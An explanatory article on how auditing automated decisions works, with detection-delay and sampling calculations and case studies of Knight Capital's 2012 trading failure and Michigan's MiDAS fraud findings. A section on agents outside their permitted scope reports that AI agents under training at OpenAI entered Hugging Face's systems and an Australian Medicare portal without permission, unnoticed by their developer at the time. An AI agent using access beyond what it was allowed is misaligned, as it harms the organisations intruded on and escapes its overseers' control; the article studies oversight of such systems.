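# Periodic and continuous audit of automated decisions made at machine speed

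## What it means to audit automated decisions

In an audit, someone independent compares evidence with a stated criterion and reports the result to people who can act on it. Auditors have long done this with account books, and they now also do it with decisions that software makes on its own, such as whether a card payment goes through, an insurer pays a claim, or a post stays online. The definition in *Fundamental Principles of Public-Sector Auditing* (2019), the basic text of INTOSAI, the international organisation of national audit offices, fits both kinds of work. Under that definition, the auditor systematically and objectively gathers and evaluates evidence to determine whether information or actual conditions conform to established criteria.

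An audit involves at least three parties: the auditor, a responsible party and the intended users of the report. If a company uses software to approve or refuse requests for payment, the company is the responsible party, and the users might be its board, a regulator or the public. The evidence is the stored record of the decisions and of the data behind them, and the criteria are the rules the decisions should follow.

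A decision can only be wrong by some standard, so an audit depends on its criteria. An auditor can check a record against "Refuse any claim that arrives more than 90 days after treatment" in seconds, but can't apply "Treat applicants fairly" until someone decides how to measure fairness. INTOSAI asks auditors to choose criteria that are relevant, understandable, complete, reliable and objective, and to make them available to the report's users. In an attestation engagement, the company measures its own decisions against the criteria and states the result, such as "fewer than one decision in ten thousand is wrong", and the auditor tests that statement. In a direct reporting engagement, the auditor measures the decisions.

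An auditor who gives "reasonable" assurance states that the subject complies in all material respects, while one who gives "limited" assurance says only that nothing has turned up to suggest otherwise. INTOSAI rules out absolute assurance, so missing a single wrong decision does not prove that an audit failed. A fairer test is whether the auditor would have caught a fault large enough to matter to the users, and early enough for them to act.

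People outside the auditing profession use the word "audit" more loosely. In the doctoral thesis *Ethics-Based Auditing of Automated Decision-Making Systems*, Mökander (2023) notes that private firms already sell audits that check these systems against ethical principles, although there is no shared understanding of such audits. As a result, outsiders have trouble verifying a company's claim that its system has passed an audit, and the claim may give them a false sense of security.

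### Auditors, managers and controls

An external auditor is from outside the organisation and usually writes for outsiders, such as shareholders or a legislature. An internal auditor works for the organisation, or for a firm it hires to do the audit, but can still be independent. The Institute of Internal Auditors' *Global Internal Audit Standards* (2024) define independence as freedom from conditions that may impair the audit function's ability to carry out its work without bias. Internal auditors have that freedom because they report to the board, and the managers whose work they examine cannot edit the findings.

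The IIA defines a control as any action by management, the board or others to manage risk and make the organisation more likely to meet its objectives. Examples include spending limits, second signatures and in-line checks, which are automatic tests that a decision must pass before it takes effect. Controls act on the decisions themselves, and an auditor examines whether those controls exist and work.

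Monitoring is easily confused with auditing because a monitor and an auditor may look at the same data with the same software. They differ in who does the checking and for whom. Monitoring is the checking that management does on its own operations. The profession usually draws the boundary with the Three Lines Model, which the Institute of Internal Auditors reissued on July 8, 2026 (The IIA, *Statements of Position*). *The IIA Updates Its Statement of Position on the Three Lines Model* (Mims, 2026) summarises the model. Managers in the first line run the processes and controls and monitor how they perform. Risk specialists in the second line support and challenge those managers. Internal audit, the third line, gives assurance and advice but takes no management decisions.

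When a team at the payment company watches the daily refusal rate on a screen, it is monitoring. A rule that blocks any payment above a set amount is a control. The auditor asks whether the screen would have shown a fault, whether anyone was looking at it, and whether the rule was switched on.

*De-Risking Automated Decisions* (Caetano, Davis and colleagues, 2022) describes the older chain of authority, in which the board sets policy, management turns it into rules, and front-line staff apply the rules and use discretion where the rules run out. Machine learning replaces the front-line staff with a team of developers and a system that works out precise rules from data and then applies them. This removes both the discretion and a person who might have noticed that a result was absurd. An auditor can ask a clerk why she refused a claim, but the rules inside a learned model may be unreadable,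 and if the system keeps no record of its reasons, the auditor has little to examine.

### Why audits became periodic

Yearly audits are older than the laws that require them. Britain first imposed a statutory audit on companies in 1844, dropped it for most sectors in 1856 and brought it back with the Companies Act of 1900 (Evans, 2003, *Auditing and audit firms in Germany*). *Public Company Auditing Around the Securities Exchange Act* (Bourveau, Breuer and colleagues, 2021) examined several decades of annual reports in the United States and found that most public companies obtained audits before the Securities and Exchange Commission, founded in 1934, made them compulsory.

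A financial audit is always an attestation engagement, in which management presents its statements and the auditor tests them. These audits were annual because businesses closed their books once a year, and the auditor had nothing complete to test until then. Internal audit has a more flexible interval. The Institute of Internal Auditors defines "periodically" as at regular intervals that depend on the organisation's needs, and doesn't specify a length.

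Auditors turned to sampling partly because comparing each entry with its voucher by hand takes time in proportion to the number of entries. Pixley nevertheless wrote in his 1881 textbook that a thorough audit should cover every transaction, and the sentence was still in the tenth edition in 1910. Practice was probably less strict, though historians disagree about how far Victorian auditors tested only a selection. American auditors moved from detailed audits to tests around the turn of the twentieth century. British auditors typically still checked vouchers, postings and additions into the 1960s, then relied increasingly on samples and on an assessment of the client's own systems.

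Periodic audit was a sensible compromise for a paper office. Clerks worked slowly, which limited the number of errors they could make in a year. The rules changed little from one year to the next, so the board could still use findings about the previous year. Most bookkeeping errors could also be corrected later without harming anyone.

### Continuous auditing

By the 1990s companies kept their books on computers, and some accounting researchers argued that there was no longer a technical reason for the old interval between audits. *Continuous Online Auditing* (Kogan, Sudit and Vasarhelyi, 1999) defined continuous auditing as auditing that produces its results at the same time as the relevant events or shortly afterwards. In the same year the Canadian and American accountancy institutes published a stricter definition, under which independent auditors give written assurance in a series of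 reports issued as the events occur or soon after. Both definitions concern timing, and neither requires the auditor to examine every transaction. A continuous audit could check a small sample every minute, while a yearly audit could cover every transaction.

People have used the term "continuous auditing" inconsistently ever since. A later article in CFO, a magazine for finance executives, reported that 32% of 305 organisations had told the Institute of Internal Auditors that they performed continuous auditing. The article added that "continuous" was the wrong word for what most practitioners did. Some people use "continuous" to mean that the auditor examines all the data.

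The independence of continuous auditing has been in dispute from the start. In CFO's *The Never Ending Audit* (2002), Vasarhelyi recalls colleagues objecting to the first such system, at Bell Laboratories: "This is not auditing, it's monitoring." He replied that auditing is supervision. His critics had a point about terminology at least. If the managers who run a system also run the tests and receive the results, the activity is continuous monitoring, however fast and thorough it is.

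### What "machine speed" means

Four real systems give a sense of the range.

- **Card fraud screening.** Visa (2019), in *Visa Prevents Approximately $25 Billion in Fraud Using Artificial Intelligence*, put the number of transactions that it screened in 2018 at more than 127 billion, each in about a millisecond. That averages roughly 4,000 a second.
- **Securities orders.** Aquilina, Budish and O'Neill (2022), in *Quantifying the High-Frequency Trading "Arms Race"*, studied message data from the London Stock Exchange and looked for races in which several trading firms react to the same opportunity. The most common length of a race was 5 to 10 millionths of a second.
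- **Insurance claims.** ProPublica (2023), in *How Cigna Saves Millions by Having Its Doctors Reject Claims Without Reading Them*, reported that software at the American health insurer Cigna flagged claims for refusal and that company doctors signed off more than 300,000 refusals in two months, at an average of 1.2 seconds each. Cigna disputed the account.
- **Content moderation.** Trujillo, Fagni and Cresci (2023), in *The DSA's Transparency Database*, counted 353 million moderation decisions that eight large platforms reported to a European Union database in its first 100 days, or about 41 a second. People made some of them.

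These figures do not all measure the same thing, and writers on the subject often run three separate properties together.

The speed of a decision determines whether a person can step in before it takes effect. Nobody can intervene in a trade that is over in ten microseconds. In the Cigna case, a person did formally intervene, but spent only 1.2 seconds doing so.

The volume of decisions determines how many errors can accumulate between two audits and how small a share of the decisions an auditor can inspect by hand. Volume can be high even when the system is not fast. A benefits agency that recalculates a million entitlements overnight could spend hours on each batch, and a mistake in the formula would still affect a million households by morning.

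The third property is how fast the system itself changes, which determines how long an audit finding accurately describes the system in use. This speed cannot be inferred from the figures above. A fraud filter that decides in a millisecond can run on the same rules for two years, while a much slower claims process can change in an afternoon, when an employee edits the list of treatments that trigger a refusal. Retraining a learned system on new data can also alter its rules without anyone writing a new one, because the software derives them from data.

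### A running example

The payment company and its numbers are invented. Its software makes 20 decisions a second, day and night, each within milliseconds, for a total of 1,728,000 a day. That rate is unremarkable, at about half the combined average of the eight platforms above and a two-hundredth of Visa's. Real traffic would rise and fall over the day.

At some point a fault begins, perhaps because a supplier has changed the format of a date and the software now misreads it in a few unusual cases. From then on, 0.1% of the decisions are wrong by the company's own written rules, an average of one every 50 seconds, or 1,728 a day. The software does not crash, and its other decisions are still right.

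Auditors cannot check every decision by hand. If each decision took two minutes to review, a single day's output would take one person 57,600 hours, or nearly 29 years of full-time work.

### The claim that periodic review is no review

Numbers like these are behind a claim that has become common in writing about AI governance. Stephen Catanzano, an analyst at the research firm Omdia, writes in TechTarget's *Building governance for machine speed* that "periodic review is essentially no review at all" for AI agents, systems that carry out tasks over many steps with little supervision. An agent might make millions of decisions before the quarterly audit begins, and the auditors would be reviewing them after the fact. The company in the example would make its first million decisions in under 14 hours.

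Much of the current advocacy for this view comes from firms that sell monitoring products or work with those that do. TechTarget discloses beneath the article that Omdia's analysts have business relationships with technology vendors. Catanzano gives no measurements of what periodic reviews have missed or what continuous ones have caught. That is a reason to ask for evidence, but the argument based on the volume of decisions holds regardless of who makes it.

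The claim also covers several different activities. Catanzano's examples of periodic review are quarterly access audits, annual compliance assessments and monthly data quality reports. Managers commonly produce the data quality reports themselves, which makes those reports a slow form of monitoring. He proposes tracking what agents do in real time, with instant alerts when they depart from normal behaviour, but that too is mainly work for the first and second lines. It might well reduce how long a fault lasts. But a company could install all of it and still have no one independent checking whether the alerts fire when they should, or whether "normal behaviour" was correct to begin with.

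## How many wrong decisions are made before an audit finds them

Suppose auditors come every T days, and a fault is equally likely to begin at any moment between two visits. A fault runs for nearly T days if it begins just after the auditors leave, but they discover it almost at once if it begins just before they arrive. The expected detection delay, which is the average time from the start of a fault to its discovery, is therefore T/2 days.

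After an audit finds the fault, the auditors still have to write up their finding and get managers to accept it, and engineers have to change the software and test the change. The software keeps making the same mistake during this time. If the work takes L days, the expected time from the start of the fault to its correction is T/2 + L.

At the payment company, the software makes 1,728 wrong decisions on each of those days. With quarterly audits (T = 90) and a month for reporting and repair (L = 30), the expected time until the repair is 45 + 30 = 75 days, during which the software makes 129,600 wrong decisions. With a daily check (T = 1) and one day for repair (L = 1), the expected time is 0.5 + 1 = 1.5 days, and the software makes 2,592 wrong decisions, a fiftieth as many.

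| Time between audits | Reporting and repair | Expected time to correction | Wrong decisions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 year | 30 days | 212.5 days | 367,200 |
| 90 days | 30 days | 75 days | 129,600 |
| 90 days | 1 day | 46 days | 79,488 |
| 1 day | 30 days | 30.5 days | 52,704 |
| 1 day | 1 day | 1.5 days | 2,592 |
| 1 hour | 1 day | 1.02 days | 1,764 |

In the quarterly case, waiting for the auditors accounts for 60% of the delay and repair for the rest. With a daily check and a one-day repair, the repair takes up two thirds of the time, and checking every hour instead would prevent only 828 wrong decisions. A company that checks daily but takes a month to act on its findings makes 52,704 wrong decisions, about twenty times as many as it would with a one-day repair. Instant alerts of the kind Catanzano proposes shorten the audit interval, T, but not the repair time, L.

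Seventy-five days is an average. Depending on when the fault begins, the company could take between 30 and 120 days to correct it, and would make between 51,840 and 207,360 wrong decisions in that time.

The formula also rests on assumptions that often fail. Faults don't begin at random times if they arrive with software changes. If a company holds back its changes until the auditors have gone and then releases them all at once, any new fault has nearly the full 90 days to run before the next audit. Uneven spacing between audits also lengthens the average delay, because a fault is more likely to begin in a long gap than in a short one. If the gaps alternate between 30 and 150 days, they still average 90, but five faults in six begin in a long gap and the expected wait rises from 45 days to 65. The delay is also longer if the auditors miss a fault because the decisions they sample contain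 no sign of it. It is shorter if customers or employees notice the fault first, sometimes long before the next audit.

### Knight Capital: 45 minutes

Knight Capital was an American broker that accounted for about a tenth of all trading in US-listed shares. On August 1, 2012, its software sent unintended orders for about 45 minutes, and the firm lost more than $460 million. The Securities and Exchange Commission reconstructed the failure in its settlement order, *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013), whose findings Knight neither admitted nor denied.

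The fault was in Knight's order router, a program that split each customer's order into smaller ones and sent them to the exchanges. The router still contained Power Peg, an old function that Knight had stopped using in 2003 but never removed. Power Peg relied on a counter to stop it once it had filled the customer's order. In 2005 Knight moved that counter to another part of the program and did not retest Power Peg. From then on, Power Peg would send orders without end if anything switched it on.

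- July 27, 2012, and the days after: Knight installed new code on the router's eight servers in stages. The new code reused the switch that had once activated Power Peg. A technician missed the eighth server, and nobody checked the work.
- August 1, 8:01 a.m.: An internal system began sending e-mails that mentioned the router and the error "Power Peg disabled". It sent 97 of them to Knight staff before the market opened at 9:30. Knight had not designed these messages as alerts, and staff generally didn't read them.
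- Market open: The eighth server started to fill customers' orders again and again. Senior staff saw a large position building up in one of the firm's accounts but could not quickly tell where it came from.
- The following 45 minutes: Engineers tried to repair the router while it was trading. In one attempt they removed the new code from the seven servers that were working properly, and those servers then began to run Power Peg as well.

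By the time Knight stopped the orders, the router had turned 212 customer orders into 4 million trades in 154 stocks. Knight held about $3.5 billion of unwanted shares and had sold about $3.15 billion of shares it did not own. Its loss averaged roughly $10 million per minute of trading.

Auditing the orders could hardly have helped. When audits are more than 45 minutes apart, the chance that one falls within a particular 45-minute period is 45 minutes divided by the time between audits, or about 3% for a daily audit and one in 2,880 for a quarterly one. An auditor who arrived in time would still have had to diagnose the fault, which Knight's own engineers misdiagnosed at least once while it was happening.

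Knight's controls, however, had been weak for more than a year. The SEC dated the shortcomings from July 2011 at the latest, when the rule on brokers' market access took effect. During that period, the compliance department made an initial assessment of the controls and staff reviewed them periodically. Under Knight's procedures, an analyst was also supposed to check that work twice a year, and the chief executive signed a certification in March 2012. None of these reviews considered whether the router might malfunction or whether Knight needed controls on installing code. In October 2011, another Knight system traded on leftover test data and lost nearly $7.5 million, and Knight responded with fixes for that particular problem.

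The SEC concluded that a written procedure requiring a simple double-check of the installation could have identified the missed server. An auditor could have noticed at any time that no such procedure existed. Repeating the same reviews every week would not have helped, because the reviewers did not ask about installation.

### Michigan's fraud findings: 23 months

In Michigan the harm built up far more slowly. The state's Unemployment Insurance Agency used a system called MiDAS to detect fraudulent benefit claims. A contractor had recommended automation partly because staff were reluctant to make fraud findings, which they saw as too harsh on claimants.

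MiDAS compared claimants' records with the wages that employers reported each quarter. If an employer gave no weekly breakdown, the software spread the total evenly over 13 weeks. Someone who worked in July and drew benefits in September could then appear to have worked while drawing benefits. The software sent the claimant a questionnaire, and if no answer came within 10 or 14 days, it recorded a finding of intentional fraud. Certain multiple-choice answers led to the same finding even when the claimant denied intentionally giving false information. The agency then demanded the benefits back, plus a penalty of two to four times that amount, and could seize tax refunds and wages to collect it.

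Judge David Lawson set out most of the chronology in the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of Michigan's *Opinion and Order Denying Motion to Certify Class*:

- October 1, 2013: MiDAS went live.
- April 2015: Claimants sued state officials in federal court.
- July 2015: Michigan's Auditor General reported that the agency did not deal effectively with mail that came back undelivered.
- August 2015: The agency turned off automatic fraud findings. An earlier order in the same case, the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of Michigan's *Cahoo et al v. SAS Analytics Inc. et al* (2020), puts the date at August 28.
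- November 2015: The US Department of Labor reported that the agency's practices violated federal law.
- April 2016: The Auditor General published a fuller performance audit.
- February 2017: The state settled the 2015 lawsuit and agreed to review its fraud findings.

The agency finished that review in August 2017. It had re-examined 62,784 unappealed findings against 49,910 people and overturned 43,928 of the findings. According to SBAM's *UIA to refund $20.8M after nearly 70% fraud cases overturned*, a news item from the state's small-business association, the agency reversed 85% of the 40,195 cases that MiDAS had resolved. It reversed 44% of the other 22,589, which MiDAS had started and an investigator had then taken up.

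A higher figure, 93%, often appears in accounts of the case. It comes from an earlier batch of 22,427 cases, which FOX 17's *State overturns thousands of unemployment fraud cases, repays millions* (2016) covered before the full review ended.

None of these percentages is an exact error rate, because under the settlement examiners overturned every finding that rested on a claimant's failure to respond, whether or not the claimant had cheated. Two of the five named plaintiffs in a later lawsuit eventually admitted fraud. For an audit's purposes the findings were still wrong, because Michigan law requires an intentional misrepresentation and nobody had established one. It's also unclear how many findings were fully automatic. The agency at one point estimated that about 14.8% might have been, but its final review attributed 64% to the computer. Staff could carry out most of the steps themselves,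 but they used the same decision trees, which may be why so many of their findings were overturned too.

MiDAS followed its programmed rules, so an auditor who compared its findings with those rules would have passed most of them. The fault was in the rules, which treated a claimant's silence as intent to deceive. The software could not determine whether a claimant had meant to mislead anyone.

Claimants and journalists did more than auditors to expose the problem. FOX 17's *New state audit highlights state unemployment agency's alleged shortcomings* (2016) recounts that local television had spent a year running stories about innocent people accused of fraud by the time the performance audit came out. Metro Times, a Detroit weekly, reported that the agency had reviewed fraud cases from the administrative court and confirmed only 8% of them. The Auditor General's first memorandum came three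 months after the lawsuit and dealt with returned mail. In the fuller performance audit, the Auditor General criticised the agency for not telling claimants the facts and reasoning behind a finding, but the agency had turned off the automatic findings nearly eight months earlier.

MiDAS made automatic findings for 696 days. The findings that the agency later reversed average about 63 a day over that period. The fault was present from launch, so if the audit schedule also began at launch, the first audit would have come a full interval T after the fault began, rather than half of it. A quarterly audit with a month for repair would have ended the findings after 120 days and about 7,600 wrong ones, and an annual audit after 395 days and about 24,900. These numbers are rough because the findings did not come at a steady rate, and they depend on the auditor asking how the software established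 intent.

### Agents outside their permitted scope: days and weeks

In two incidents in 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was training or testing internally entered systems without permission. OpenAI learned of both incidents only afterwards.

From July 11 to 13, OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Hugging Face ended the attack two days after detecting it (Tom's Hardware, *OpenAI took ten days to tell Hugging Face*). On July 16 it disclosed the breach without knowing who was responsible (The Record, *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*). OpenAI had begun an internal investigation by July 19. The next day its staff contacted Hugging Face and realised that both companies were looking at the same event (Willison, 2026, *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack*). OpenAI therefore took nine days from the start of the attack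 to trace it to its own agents, although Hugging Face had detected the attack while it was still happening.

The other incident took much longer to surface. On June 18 (June 19 in Australia), an agent gained access to a statistics portal for Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* gives the dates that follow, which come from documents released to the Australian parliament. OpenAI had recorded the incident internally by August 12. It e-mailed Services Australia, which runs the portal, on September 10. Staff there read the message the next day and took the portal offline on September 15.

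In the formula, discovery took 54 days, and reporting and repair took another 34. Those figures are close to the 45 and 30 days expected under quarterly audits at the payment company. But here the agent had finished long before the 88 days were up, while the weakness in the portal stayed open throughout. Services Australia found the e-mail almost 36 hours after it arrived, during a "daily sweep" of the inbox. A sweep that ran every 24 hours and caught everything would have found it sooner.

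Anews' *OpenAI apologizes to Australia over unauthorized AI access to government websites* (2026) reports that OpenAI came across the Medicare access while reviewing earlier training and evaluation work after the Hugging Face attack. This review was not a scheduled audit, and without the attack OpenAI might have taken far longer to look. In *How we will do better for Australia* (2026), OpenAI apologised and conceded that it should have handled its response better.

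### When a shorter interval helps

How fast harm builds up determines whether an audit can prevent any of it. Knight's losses came in 45 minutes, so moving from yearly to quarterly or even daily audits of its orders would have made almost no difference. Only a control that acted on the orders before they left the router could have prevented most of the damage, and the SEC faulted Knight for lacking an adequate one. In Michigan, each month cut from the delay would have prevented roughly 1,900 or more findings that the agency later withdrew. Some people had more than one finding, so the number of people spared would have been somewhat lower.

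A shorter interval between audits is useful whether or not the harm can be undone, but it is more useful when it can. Suppose the payment company's date fault makes the software refuse valid payments. Once the company finds the fault, it can go back through its records and pay the people it refused, so finding the fault earlier prevents new errors and also shortens the wait for everyone already affected. If the same fault instead makes the software approve payments to thieves, who withdraw the money within minutes, finding it a week earlier still prevents about 12,000 further wrong approvals but doesn't recover any of the money already gone.

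Reversible harm can also become permanent before the next audit. Michigan claimants had 30 days to appeal a fraud finding, but many learned of the finding only after the deadline because the agency failed to notify them properly. Audits with an expected delay of 75 days would often have caught the error too late for an ordinary appeal.

Patti Jo Cahoo, the lead plaintiff in the later lawsuit, filed for bankruptcy before the agency reversed its finding against her. In May 2015 the agency told her to repay $7,095 and charged her a penalty of $28,380. She filed in September 2016, listing the agency's claim among her debts, and the agency overturned its finding in February 2017. The court did not decide whether the penalty had caused the bankruptcy.

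The Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency announced in *Michigan's unemployment agency completes review of fraud determination cases* (2017) that it was refunding more than $20.8 million. Bridge Michigan, a news site, reported a further $20 million settlement in the fall of 2022, seven years after the agency turned off the automatic findings. The L in the formula ends when a system stops making new mistakes, but correcting the old ones can take much longer.

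The Medicare portal falls between these cases. Once an agent has read a file, nobody can undo that, but if OpenAI had found the access in June, Services Australia could have closed the portal months earlier.

### What investigators found afterwards

At Knight, people had live information about the fault but couldn't make sense of it. The e-mails named Power Peg, and the firm's monitoring screen showed the unwanted position growing. But someone had to be watching the screen, which did not display the applicable limits and lagged when trading was heavy. The SEC's investigators later connected the e-mails to the missed server, and that server to the untested change of 2005. They also examined the earlier reviews and established why these had missed the gap. No alarm on the router could have revealed that reason. The settlement required Knight to hire an independent consultant to examine how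 it developed software and controlled its risks. Knight also paid $12 million (SEC, 2013).

In Michigan, the later reviews challenged the rules themselves, whereas a check on whether MiDAS was working as designed would only have tested whether the system followed them. The Department of Labor objected that the agency was finding intentional fraud without having staff assess the claimant's intent or credibility, and that it sometimes calculated overpayments from estimated wages. The agency then re-examined its findings and listed which ones to reverse and what refunds to pay. An alert in 2013 might have stopped the system sooner, but someone would still have had to review the cases already decided.

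OpenAI discovered the Medicare access, and access to systems at three other Australian organisations, when it looked back through what it described as billions of agent runs. No live check had alerted the company to these at the time. OpenAI might have had a suitable live check available for the Hugging Face attack. In its technical report on that incident, OpenAI (2026) maintains that the safeguards it uses in production would have detected the agents' behaviour as unsafe, although the company was judging its own product after the event.

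OpenAI also asked two outside research organisations, METR and Redwood Research, to analyse what the agents had done. Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) reports that the two organisations published 91 pages in August. OpenAI had limited their analysis to the events of July 7 to 13, which excluded the June access in Australia.

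## What a sample of decisions can and cannot show

The estimates so far assume that an audit finds any fault present when it begins. But auditors usually check only a sample of decisions, which may include none of the wrong ones.

Suppose a fraction p of all decisions are wrong and an auditor picks n decisions at random. Each pick has a probability of 1 − p of being correct, so the probability that all n are correct is (1 − p)^n. The auditor therefore sees at least one error with probability

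P = 1 − (1 − p)^n

| Decisions sampled (n) | 1% wrong | 0.1% wrong | 0.01% wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25 | 22.2% | 2.5% | 0.25% |
| 60 | 45.3% | 5.8% | 0.6% |
| 300 | 95.1% | 25.9% | 3.0% |
| 3,000 | over 99.9% | 95.0% | 25.9% |

At the payment company, where the fault makes 0.1% of decisions wrong, an auditor who reviews 60 decisions has a 5.8% chance of seeing an error. Otherwise, the auditor correctly reports that the sample contained no errors, even though the fault is present.

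The total number of decisions does not appear in the formula, so a sample of 60 has the same chance of catching the fault whether it comes from one day's 1,728,000 decisions or from a quarter's 155 million. The Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB), which sets the rules for audits of companies listed in the United States, states in its sampling standard, *AS 2315*, that the size of the population has virtually no effect on the sample size an auditor needs, unless the population is very small. At two minutes a decision, 100 hours of review therefore give a 95% chance of catching a one-in-a-thousand fault, however many decisions the system makes.

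### The rule of three

If a fraction p of decisions are wrong, the probability that a random sample of n decisions contains no errors is (1 − p)^n. To be 95% sure of seeing at least one error, an auditor needs a sample large enough to bring this probability down to 0.05, which gives n = ln 0.05 / ln(1 − p). Since ln 0.05 is about −3 and ln(1 − p) is about −p for small p, n is roughly 3/p. Statisticians call this the rule of three. To catch a fault that affects 1% of decisions, an auditor needs to sample about 300 of them. The sample rises to 3,000 for a fault that affects 0.1% and 30,000 for 0.01%.

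An auditor who checks n decisions and finds no errors can rule out error rates above about 3/n with 95% confidence. For 60 decisions that limit is 5%, which matches an example in the PCAOB's sampling standard. In the example, the auditor sets a "tolerable rate" of 5%, the highest rate of departures from a control that would not change the auditor's view of it. If 60 items show no departures, the auditor may conclude that the risk of a true rate above 5% is acceptably low. If the true rate were exactly 5%, 4.6% of such samples would show no departures.

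At the payment company, 5% is 86,400 wrong decisions a day, fifty times as many as the fault produces. The PCAOB's example is about departures from a control, such as a missing approval on a payment that someone had properly authorised, and many of those do no harm. An auditor who counts wrong decisions needs a lower tolerable rate. Volume hardly affects the formula, but it matters in choosing that rate. An error rate of 5% means 50 errors a year for a small office with 1,000 yearly invoices, and nearly 7.8 million a quarter for this company.

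### Sampling and delay together

If an audit can miss the fault, the expected delay grows. The first audit after the fault begins comes T/2 days later on average, as before. Each audit finds the fault with probability P, so it takes 1/P audits on average, and every audit after the first adds another T days. With L days for reporting and repair, the expected time to correction is roughly

T/2 + T(1/P − 1) + L

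For quarterly samples of 60, that is 45 + 1,455 + 30 = 1,530 days, or more than four years.

| Decisions sampled each quarter | Review time | Expected time to correction | Wrong decisions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25 | 50 minutes | 3,628 days | 6.3 million |
| 60 | 2 hours | 1,530 days | 2.6 million |
| 300 | 10 hours | 332 days | 574,000 |
| 3,000 | 100 hours | 80 days | 138,000 |

These are averages, and individual results vary widely. With samples of 60, the fault has about a 9% chance of going undetected through 40 audits in a row, which would take ten years.

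Spreading reviews over time also shortens the expected time to correction, provided there are enough reviews. If an auditor reviews 60 decisions every day, or 5,400 a quarter, and repair still takes 30 days, the expected time to correction falls to 47 days. It is 75 days if the auditor reviews the same 5,400 in one quarterly session. At 60 reviews a quarter, timing makes little difference, because the auditor must review 1,000 decisions on average to find a wrong one, which takes about four years on any schedule.

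The formula assumes that the fault is constant, that nobody else notices it, and that each sample comes from decisions made after the fault began. If the first sample covers the whole quarter, some of its decisions predate the fault, which adds about 45 days to the estimate for samples of 60.

The assumption that the auditor recognises every error on sight is more doubtful. The PCAOB warns that auditors may fail to recognise misstatements in documents they examine, and that examining every item would not prevent this. If an auditor recognises only half the errors, the fault is in effect half as common, and the expected time roughly doubles, to 3,030 days.

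One error must also be enough to start an investigation. In the PCAOB's example, two or more departures among 60 items suggest that the true rate is too high, which leaves a single departure to the auditor's judgement. An auditor at the payment company who acted only on two errors in the same sample would wait about 145 years on average before acting. The PCAOB also tells auditors to consider the cause of each departure as well as the count. With software, the cause can show that a single error is part of a recurring fault, because an engineer can run the same payment again and see the program repeat the mistake.

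### Errors that random samples miss

Some faults are hard to find because they affect a small group. Suppose all the wrong decisions at the payment company involve suppliers that recently changed their file formats, and that these suppliers account for 2% of payments. One in twenty of their payments then goes wrong. A random sample of 60 payments contains an average of 1.2 from these suppliers, and those will probably be correct.

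A random sample can miss a short burst of wrong decisions, even a severe one. If the software decided everything wrongly for 45 minutes, as long as Knight's router ran out of control, it would make 54,000 wrong decisions. That is one in every 2,880 decisions made in the quarter, so a random sample of 60 would have a 2% chance of including at least one of them, and a sample of 3,000 would have a 65% chance. Later audits could not find the burst if they sampled only decisions made since the previous audit. The PCAOB advises auditors to use a method that can select items from the entire period, because a sample from the final week alone would miss any earlier burst.

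Other errors are invisible in any single record. Suppose the software refuses 2% of payments from one district and 1% of otherwise similar payments from another. Each refusal may be defensible, so an auditor who reviews them one at a time will pass them all. The disparity appears only when someone compares refusal rates over thousands of decisions. Duplicate payments also look valid until the auditor sees both. If the company paid 1,728 invoices twice every day, a quarterly sample of 60 would have about a one in 44 million chance of including both payments from even one pair. The auditor has to search the records for matches instead.

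A sample of decisions also cannot include decisions that the software never made. The PCAOB's standard explains that sampling recorded accounting items will not reveal omitted ones, so the auditor has to sample from a source that includes them. To find payment requests that the software lost, an auditor would sample the requests received and check that each has a decision.

### Directing the sample at risk

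Auditors can improve their chances of finding problems by dividing decisions into groups, sampling each group separately (stratified sampling), and taking more from the groups where they expect trouble. The PCAOB allows both methods. It also tells auditors to examine each item for which they cannot justify the risk of sampling, such as a payment large enough to matter by itself.

If the auditor still reviews 60 decisions but takes 30 from the suppliers that changed their formats and 30 from everyone else, the chance of seeing an error rises from 5.8% to 79%, because 5% of the decisions in the first group are wrong. The expected time to correction falls from 1,530 days to about 100.

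But the auditor has to suspect file formats before seeing any errors, and the records have to show which suppliers changed theirs. If the fault lies entirely among the other 98% of payments, only half the sample can include a faulty payment, and the expected time to find one rises to about 2,970 days. Grouping payments by size would not help find a fault that affects large and small payments equally.

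Error rates from a directed sample also need to be weighted by each group's share of all payments. If the auditor finds two errors among the 30 risky payments and none among the other 30, the 6.7% error rate applies only to the risky 2% of payments, so the estimated rate for the company is about 0.13%. Dividing two by 60 would give 3.3%, which is 25 times too high.

### Why auditors may test software only once

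The sampling formula suits clerks better than it suits software. A clerk who has handled 1,000 claims correctly can still make a mistake on the next, whereas a fixed program produces the same output for the same input under the same conditions. An auditor who understands the program can also construct the cases that matter instead of waiting for them to occur. To check a rule that blocks payments above $10,000, the auditor needs a payment just below the limit, one exactly at it and one just above.

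Auditors call testing an automated control on a single item a "test of one". *AS 2201*, the PCAOB's standard for auditing a company's controls over financial reporting, sets no number of items but supports the reasoning. Because fully automated controls generally do not fail through human error, the standard allows "benchmarking", in which auditors test a control once to establish a baseline. In later years they may skip that test if they verify that the control has not changed, and if they continue to test the company's controls over program changes, access to programs and computer operations and find that they still work.

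The PCAOB does not specify how long a baseline stays valid. The consulting firm Protiviti (2022) says three years is generally an appropriate interval, but that high-risk areas such as revenue may not qualify for benchmarking.

AS 2201 also requires auditors to test a control directly, and they may not infer from an absence of errors that it works. A sample of sixty correct payments, none above the $10,000 limit, does not show whether the system enforces that limit.

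For fixed rules, a few well-chosen tests can be far more informative than thousands of random ones. In Michigan, an auditor who traced one claim with an unanswered questionnaire through MiDAS would have seen that the software treated a missing reply as fraud. The auditor would still have had to compare that result with the law.

One test covers only the kind of case the auditor tried. Ten yes-or-no conditions in a program can combine in 1,024 ways, and an error may affect only one of them. The auditor must also know that the tested program is the one in use. At Knight, a test on any of the seven correctly updated servers would not have exposed the fault on the eighth. AS 2201 mentions reports of when a company's programs were last compiled as possible evidence that a control has not changed. Comparing such reports across all eight servers should have revealed the mismatch.

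Even that comparison does not detect the payment company's fault, because the supplier changed its date format while the company's program stayed the same. AS 2201 covers the general problem that an automated control may depend on outside tables and data. For example, a control designed for positive amounts stops working when negative amounts appear. An auditor who looked only for changes to the program would wrongly conclude that the baseline was still valid.

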